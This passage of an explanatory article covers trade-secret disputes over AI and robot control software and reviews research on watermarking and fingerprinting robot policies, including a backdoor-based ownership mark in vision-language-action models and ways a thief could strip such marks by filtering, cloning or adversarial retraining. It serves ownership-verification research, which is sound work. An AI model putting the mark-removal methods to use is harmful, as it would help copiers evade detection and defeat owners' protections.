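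OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNBC, which first reported the letter in English, and does not appear to have answered publicly since. The letter announced a lawsuit, but CNBC said JoyIn had only begun the process of filing one. Even if every date is right, the claim would face a legal obstacle because JoyIn had published these ideas on its website and presented them to competitors, so they were no longer secret. Copyright might protect the website's design but not the ideas.

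### Receiving a secret without asking for it

A company that hires a rival's engineer may learn about the rival's training methods without asking. The case that best shows when this makes the company liable is xAI's against OpenAI, another developer of language models. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. By the end, xAI's case depended on a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4, so the alleged secrets resemble the know-how behind a robot's policy.

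The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in February 2026 but let xAI try again, according to Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden. It dismissed the case for good on 15 June. Judge Rita Lin gave two main reasons in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

First, xAI had not alleged enough to suggest that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. Li's first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI did not say that he had displayed that slide, and the label might have referred to his promise to keep the recruitment process private. The judge noted that asking candidates about their previous work is a normal part of hiring.

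The second reason would have defeated the claim even if OpenAI had known. Acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received what Li told it. If a robot company's new recruit volunteers the reward terms from a previous job, the company is therefore probably not liable for hearing them, but it becomes liable if it knowingly uses them. Because a dismissal at this stage tests the complaint rather than the evidence, the judge did not decide whether Li had kept xAI's secrets to himself or whether OpenAI's models had used them.

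Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July, may be a stronger claim than xAI's. Apple alleges that a former employee used a company laptop and a login flaw to download confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that another asked candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. An analysis on Mondaq, a website for lawyers' articles, contrasts this alleged active conduct with xAI's claim. Apple's allegations concern hardware and remain unproven.

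### Proving that a stolen method shaped a network

If xAI's case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets. In ordinary disputes, the product itself often contains evidence of copying. A Mondaq article cites a case in which one company's design software had the same odd bugs as another's, which was unlikely unless somebody had copied the code. Evidence that clear is rare with neural networks, because even their developers can't trace most of a network's abilities to particular data or lines of code.

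A copied control policy might contain more evidence of its origin than a language model trained with a stolen method. A high-fidelity copy reproduces the original's faults, so it would be suspicious if two robots fell on the same unusual turns. Suppose the patrol robot and a competitor's robot share three odd faults. A copy would have a 90% chance of each fault, and an independently developed policy a 20% chance. If the faults are independent, the match is (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91, times as likely if the competitor copied the policy as if it developed its own. An initial 1% probability of copying would then rise to about 48%, just short of the civil standard of more likely than not. A fourth shared fault would raise it to 81%.

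The weak point is the assumed 20% chance that an independent policy shares each fault. If both companies started from the same free base model, that chance might be 60%, and three matches would raise the probability of copying from 1% to only about 3%. The attack experiments described earlier suggest that shared faults are common, since some patches and misleading instructions built against one VLA also disrupted others. A thief can also remove the evidence by retraining the copy until the faults disappear. Hidden ownership marks are meant to provide a signal that an independent policy would almost never show.

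Unusually fast development is also becoming weaker evidence of copying. It persuaded the judge in the WeRide case, but a start-up can now download a general policy, tune it on 100 demonstrations and have a robot doing simple tabletop work within days. A court can't tell whether ten weeks of development is suspiciously fast without knowing what the start-up began with.

If a company stole reward terms or simulator settings and trained its own policy with them, the policy's weights may contain no recognisable trace of the stolen material. The best evidence would be in the company's training code, logs and messages. A plaintiff normally sees these only after the court has let the case proceed, and xAI's case never reached that stage. In the Valeo case, by contrast, the police had already searched the engineer's home and found Valeo documents on the wall of his workspace and source code on his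 laptop.

### What lawsuits miss and what they exaggerate

Every case above in which someone allegedly took control software or other files from a robot or self-driving company involved a current or former employee. Copying by insiders therefore dominates the known disputes, but it may not be the most common kind overall. An employer can often check its logs to see what a departing engineer downloaded, but it has no comparable record when a customer reads a file from a robot in a private workshop. If the customer bypassed no lock and breached no contract, the maker may also have no legal claim, so lawful copying rarely appears in court records.

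No court appears to have ruled on the copying of a robot's control policy from its behaviour. There may have been no such copying worth suing over, or nobody may have detected it.

Cost also keeps some disputes out of court. OpenAI has asked xAI to pay $1.04 million in legal fees for a case that ended before the two sides exchanged evidence, and it says this is only part of what it spent. The phone-packing skill in the earlier example cost $336,000 to develop. Its owner would rarely spend three times as much to sue a cloner, especially one in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce. Arbitration keeps other disputes private. According to a footnote in Tesla's complaint, Li and Tesla had agreed to arbitrate trade secret claims, except when seeking urgent court orders.

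Lawsuits can also make theft look more common than it is. Companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to figures in the Mondaq analysis of the xAI and Apple cases. That total covers every industry, most of the cases have nothing to do with robots, and a filing records what one side alleges. California bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an employer there may sue over secrets because it has few other ways to stop an engineer from taking their skills elsewhere.

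One theft can also produce several cases. Moniruzzaman's led to a prosecution and three lawsuits against Nvidia, two in Germany and one in the United States, so counting cases would count one engineer's conduct four times. Not every copied file is misused. The second former Valeo engineer had emailed himself a company document in connection with his doctoral thesis, and the American judge found no real dispute that he never opened it again after leaving the company.

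## Tests of marks that let an owner recognise a copy

An owner who accuses somebody of copying has to show that the suspect policy descends from theirs. Equal performance does not prove this, because a competent rival could have trained its own policy for the same job. Similar movements are also weak evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared a VLA's responses with those of a separately tuned model that did the same tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the separately tuned model scored 0.998, while a true descendant of the VLA scored 0.999.

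A test of ownership can miss a real copy or wrongly flag an independent policy as a copy. Changing the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common, so a detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Suppose the probability of copying is 1% before the test, as in the earlier example of shared faults. If the test catches every copy but also flags 1% of independent policies, a positive result raises that probability to only about 50%. If it flags 0.1% of them, the probability rises to about 91%.

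Researchers often combine both errors in one number, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked policy scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An owner can recognise a copy by a watermark, which the owner adds to the policy, or by a fingerprint, a peculiarity the policy already has. The owner must plan a watermark before release but can take a fingerprint from a policy that is already in use.

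### A secret sequence that the copies never learned

In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu proposed what was apparently the first watermark for learned policies. The owner invents a few states that cannot occur in normal use and trains the policy to respond to them with a secret sequence of actions. Chen and colleagues built a version for CartPole with five such states. During training, each correct action earned a point and led to another secret state, while a wrong action lost a point and ended the episode.

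To check a suspect policy, the owner needs black-box access, because somebody has to feed it the invented states. The sequence should also be long, because an unmarked policy can answer a short one correctly by luck. If both of CartPole's actions are equally likely, the chance of this is at least 1 in 32 for five states and about 1 in a million for 20 different states.

Chen and colleagues marked nine policies, three for each of three training algorithms, and copied them with the imitation method described earlier. The copies balanced the pole as well as their originals but behaved quite differently on the secret sequence, so they did not carry the mark. They had learned from ordinary pole-balancing, where the secret states never come up, so nothing in their training favoured the secret answers. An exact copy of the weights would have kept the mark.

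*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) describes a later scheme that uses states from the policy's normal environment instead of invented ones. The marked behaviour does no damage in these states, and the test compares how likely the original and the suspect are to choose each action. A copy could in principle pick up the mark, since these states can occur in ordinary recordings. However, the owner has to change the training process and the rewards to insert the mark, and needs to know the suspect's action probabilities to detect it.

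### A signature in the robot's random motion

Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), the method in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, puts the mark into ordinary operation, so that the owner can look for it without touching the robot. It works on policies that act slightly at random:

a = μ(o) + Σ(o)W

Here μ(o) is the policy's average action for observation o, and Σ(o) sets how far the actual action strays from that average. W is normally a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The owner replaces it with numbers that look random but come from a secret seed, and filters them to concentrate their energy in a secret band of frequencies. The robot's movements then jitter slightly in a pattern that only the owner can regenerate.

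The filter makes each value of W a weighted sum of independent random numbers X:

Wₖ = (h₀Xₖ + h₁Xₖ₋₁ + …) / √(h₀² + h₁² + …)

A weighted sum of independent numbers drawn from bell curves also follows a bell curve. Its mean is zero because every X has a mean of zero, and dividing by the square root makes its variance 1. Each action, taken by itself, therefore has the same distribution as in the unmarked policy.

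The proof does not cover sequences of actions, which the mark does change. If h₀ is 1, h₁ is −1 and the other weights are zero, consecutive values of W have a correlation of −0.5, so a push one way tends to precede a push the other way. This can affect performance. On a simulated pendulum, one frequency band made the policy worse at its task, so the researchers had to move to lower frequencies.

To check a suspect, the owner regenerates W, stretches it to fit each plausible control rate and compares it with the recorded movement. The comparison uses coherency, which works like a correlation coefficient for a single frequency and ranges from 0 to 1. The robot's inertia and motors may weaken or delay the trembling, but this doesn't change the coherency as long as the effect is linear and constant over time. Other movement and noise do lower it:

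C² = q / (q + 1)

C is the coherency, and q is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else in the recording at that frequency. If the two powers are equal, C is about 0.71. If everything else has nine times the power of the mark, C falls to 0.32. Real robots are also not perfectly linear, for instance when a foot hits the floor, and this can lower C further.

In simulation, CoNoCo distinguished marked from unmarked policies almost perfectly on a navigation task, a pendulum and HalfCheetah, using recordings of about 1,000 actions that lasted 25 to 50 seconds. Detection also worked well from video of the simulated robots. On a real RoboMaster, a wheeled robot, driving to random targets, CoNoCo was among the best of four methods at detection, and the mark did not noticeably reduce the robot's reward. A competing method's sine-wave mark was also easy to detect, but its detector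 responded to the wrong secret key as well, so it could not identify the policy's owner.

Tests on real robots give only limited support for the idea of checking a robot on security footage. The RoboMaster test used motion capture, which tracks a robot with several cameras, and all the video came from simulators. The RoboMaster test also had only 40 recordings of the unmarked policy. Even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

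An owner can check for CoNoCo's mark using only a recording of the robot's movement. But the mark is in the code that supplies the random numbers, not in the weights. A thief who copies only the weights can remove the mark by running them with ordinary random numbers or by switching the randomness off. This follows from the design, although the paper does not test it. CoNoCo can therefore expose somebody who resells the complete software, but not a cloner who writes new code to run the network.

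A thief who keeps the original code could instead filter out the secret band. The researchers argue that this would damage the policy, and it did in their numerical test. But that test assumed that 60% of the policy's own signal lay in the band, and the researchers advise owners to choose a band that the policy hardly uses. Filtering out such a band would do little damage. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* reports a filtering test on a simpler mark, a sine wave added to π0.5's actions. With the threshold set for 1% false accusations, the filter cut detection from 82% to 17% and changed the actions only modestly.

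Behavioural cloning should remove CoNoCo's mark too. The researchers discussed this possibility but did not test it. A copy trained to minimise its squared error learns the average action for each observation, and W averages to zero. A copy that also learns how widely the actions vary will draw its own random numbers. If the observation includes the previous action, as Spot's does, the copy might learn that consecutive deviations are related, but it still could not reproduce the secret sequence the detector looks for.

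### What cloning did to a mark in the random seed

The closest experiment used another mark hidden in random numbers. Models such as π0.5 generate each chunk of actions from a block of random numbers, z, called the seed. In the method that *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* proposes, the owner replaces the seed of up to five chunks per episode with

z′ = √(1 − β²)z + βr

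where r looks random but comes from a secret key. The variance of z′ is (1 − β²) + β² = 1, so it follows the same bell curve as z. The researchers set β to 1, which means that the marked chunks used r alone.

The owner needs a record of the commands that reach the suspect's motors and of what the robot observed, but not the suspect's weights. Using the original model, the owner searches for the seed that would have produced those commands and measures how well it matches the secret key, compared with 32 wrong keys. One episode often gives weak evidence, so the owner adds up the scores from n episodes. The gap between marked and unmarked policies grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. With 1% false accusations, the detection rate is about

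Φ(d√n − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below x, and d is the gap for one episode in standard deviations. For π0.5 on one group of simulated tasks, the AUC for a single episode was 0.90, which corresponds to a d of about 1.8. The formula then gives a detection rate of 30% for one episode and practically 100% for 16.

With 16 episodes, the measured detection rate was 100% for both models the researchers tested, on both a one-armed and a two-armed simulated robot. In one of these four cases, the method wrongly flagged 2.4% of unmarked groups of episodes as marked, instead of the intended 1%. Strong smoothing of the commands, or random jitter, could also hide the mark. On the one-armed robot, either one cut detection of π0.5 to below 20% even with 64 episodes, and the robot still did its tasks.

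The researchers then trained student models on the marked models' actions and ran them with ordinary random numbers. Detection fell to chance, with an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, a model that predicts how the scene will change before it chooses an action. This supports the argument that cloning would remove CoNoCo's mark, but the two methods differ enough that CoNoCo should be tested separately.

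A cruder mark partly survived. It used the robot's current state to select one of 20 to 160 fixed shifts to the seed. The same state always produced the same shift, so the students had a consistent pattern to learn. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.87, which is too low to justify an accusation from a single score. Even at 0.87, an unmarked student would outscore a marked one about one time in eight. A thief could also find the repeated pattern, and the design leaves fewer distinct keys for different customers.

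### A hidden response inside a VLA

Sun and colleagues' method, GuardVLA, puts the mark into the weights themselves. It works in four steps:

1. The owner adds a faint pattern that encodes a secret message to the camera images in the training data, and tunes the VLA on these images with the normal actions.
2. The owner also tunes two comparison models, one on unaltered images and one on images with random other messages.
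3. The owner trains two replacement parts for the VLA. One is a projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. The other is a classifier, which takes the place of the part that outputs actions. Together they learn to give a high score with the marked model and a low one with the comparison models.
4. To check a suspect, the owner first confirms that it still does its tasks, then swaps in both parts and reads the classifier's confidence that the model carries the mark.

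The mark is harmless in normal use because it shows up only after the swap. The table gives results on the four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks, with success rates averaged over the groups.

| Model | Success without the mark | Success with the mark | Confidence for marked models | Highest confidence for a comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.1% | 99.7–100% | 0.6% |
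| VLA-Adapter | 95.2% | 96.0% | 99.9–100% | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% |

Changes in success for single groups ranged from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 3.6. The unmarked models were officially released versions, so some of these differences may come from separate training runs rather than the mark.

The confidence figures are averages of the classifier's output for a handful of models, not detection rates, and a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues tested a version with the classifier but no replacement projector, the classifier gave 98% confidence that an unmarked official model carried the mark. The complete method corrected this error, but only a trial on many independently trained VLAs could measure how often it wrongly identifies a model as a copy.

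The mark survived further training. The researchers tuned a model marked on one group of tasks on another group until it succeeded almost 99% of the time, and the classifier's confidence stayed close to 100%. Confidence also stayed close to 100% when they retrained a model to use one camera view instead of two, compressed the weights to 4 bits, or trained the model to defeat the detector. The compression and the training against the detector each reduced task success by about ten percentage points.

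Sun and colleagues also prove that the mark survives if tuning moves the weights by less than

Δ / 2L

where Δ is the gap between the detector's scores for marked and unmarked models, and L limits how quickly the score can change as the weights change. They give no measured values for Δ or L, so the proof explains why light tuning might leave the mark intact but not how much tuning is safe for the owner.

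The mark probably would not pass to a copy made by behavioural cloning. A thief who tunes a free VLA on recordings starts from weights that never carried the mark, and a marked model is supposed to act normally in ordinary use, so its recorded actions should not teach the copy the hidden response. This is also an inference, because Sun and colleagues did not test a copy that started from other weights. They report that the mark survived distillation, with confidence still at 100%, but their student began as an identical copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps, which is closer to light tuning than to making a new copy.

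GuardVLA also requires unusually deep access, because the owner has to replace a component inside the suspect model and read the result. A thief is unlikely to allow this without a court order. An expert with full access could compare the model's weights with the original's, so the method is most useful when the suspect's operator opens the necessary interfaces but keeps the weights private. Preparation is fairly cheap, as tuning the two comparison models took about 457 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the rate of $3 an hour used earlier.

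### Fingerprints made from existing weaknesses

Tekgul and Asokan's method, FLARE, leaves the policy unchanged and looks for weaknesses that distinguish it from others. Its fingerprint is a set of masks, which are faint patterns that can be added to almost any image the original sees to make it choose wrong actions. The owner keeps only masks that don't cause the same errors in independently trained policies. During a check, a neutral judge adds each of ten masks to the suspect's images for 40 steps and compares its actions with the original's. A mask counts as a vote for theft if the two policies agree on at least half of the steps, and the majority decides.

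Tekgul and Asokan tested FLARE on six policies for the video games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. It recognised exact copies of all six, and no independent policy received a majority of votes for theft. The second result is weaker evidence against false accusations than it appears, because the test lacked the hardest case, a new policy trained with the same algorithm as the original. The researchers tested each original against 15 independent policies. Ten used different algorithms, and the five that used the same algorithm were the ones the researchers had used to select the masks.

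A dishonest owner could skip the selection step. When the researchers skipped it for one training algorithm on Pong, the masks won five to eight of ten votes against independent policies. They suggest that the judge limit the masks' strength and test them on other independent policies. Registering the fingerprint with a timestamp would stop a thief from inventing a competing one later.

Copies that the researchers had tuned or pruned (stripped of some connections) usually kept the fingerprint, and those that lost it also played much worse. But a thief could remove the fingerprint from one Pong policy by training the copy to resist altered inputs. After that, none of the ten masks produced a vote for theft, and the copy still played perfectly. When the owner had already trained a Pong policy in this way, its fingerprint survived the same attack.

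On a robot, a FLARE check would require control over what the suspect senses and a record of its actions. It could also be dangerous, since 40 wrong actions at 50 a second last 0.8 seconds, long enough for the patrol robot to fall. The judge would therefore have to hang the robot from a frame or run its policy in a simulator. FLARE handles only choices between separate actions, such as button presses in a game. Tekgul and Asokan suggest extending it to continuous commands by measuring how much the suspect's actions differ from the original's, but they have not tried this.

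A fingerprint might survive behavioural cloning better than a hidden watermark, because a faithful copy may inherit the original's weaknesses. Tekgul and Asokan tried to test this by making copies with Chen and colleagues' extraction method, but none of the copies played well. They suspect that the method had worked on simpler tasks. The question remains open, and their failure is also a reason to doubt that the successful copying on CartPole would carry over to harder tasks.
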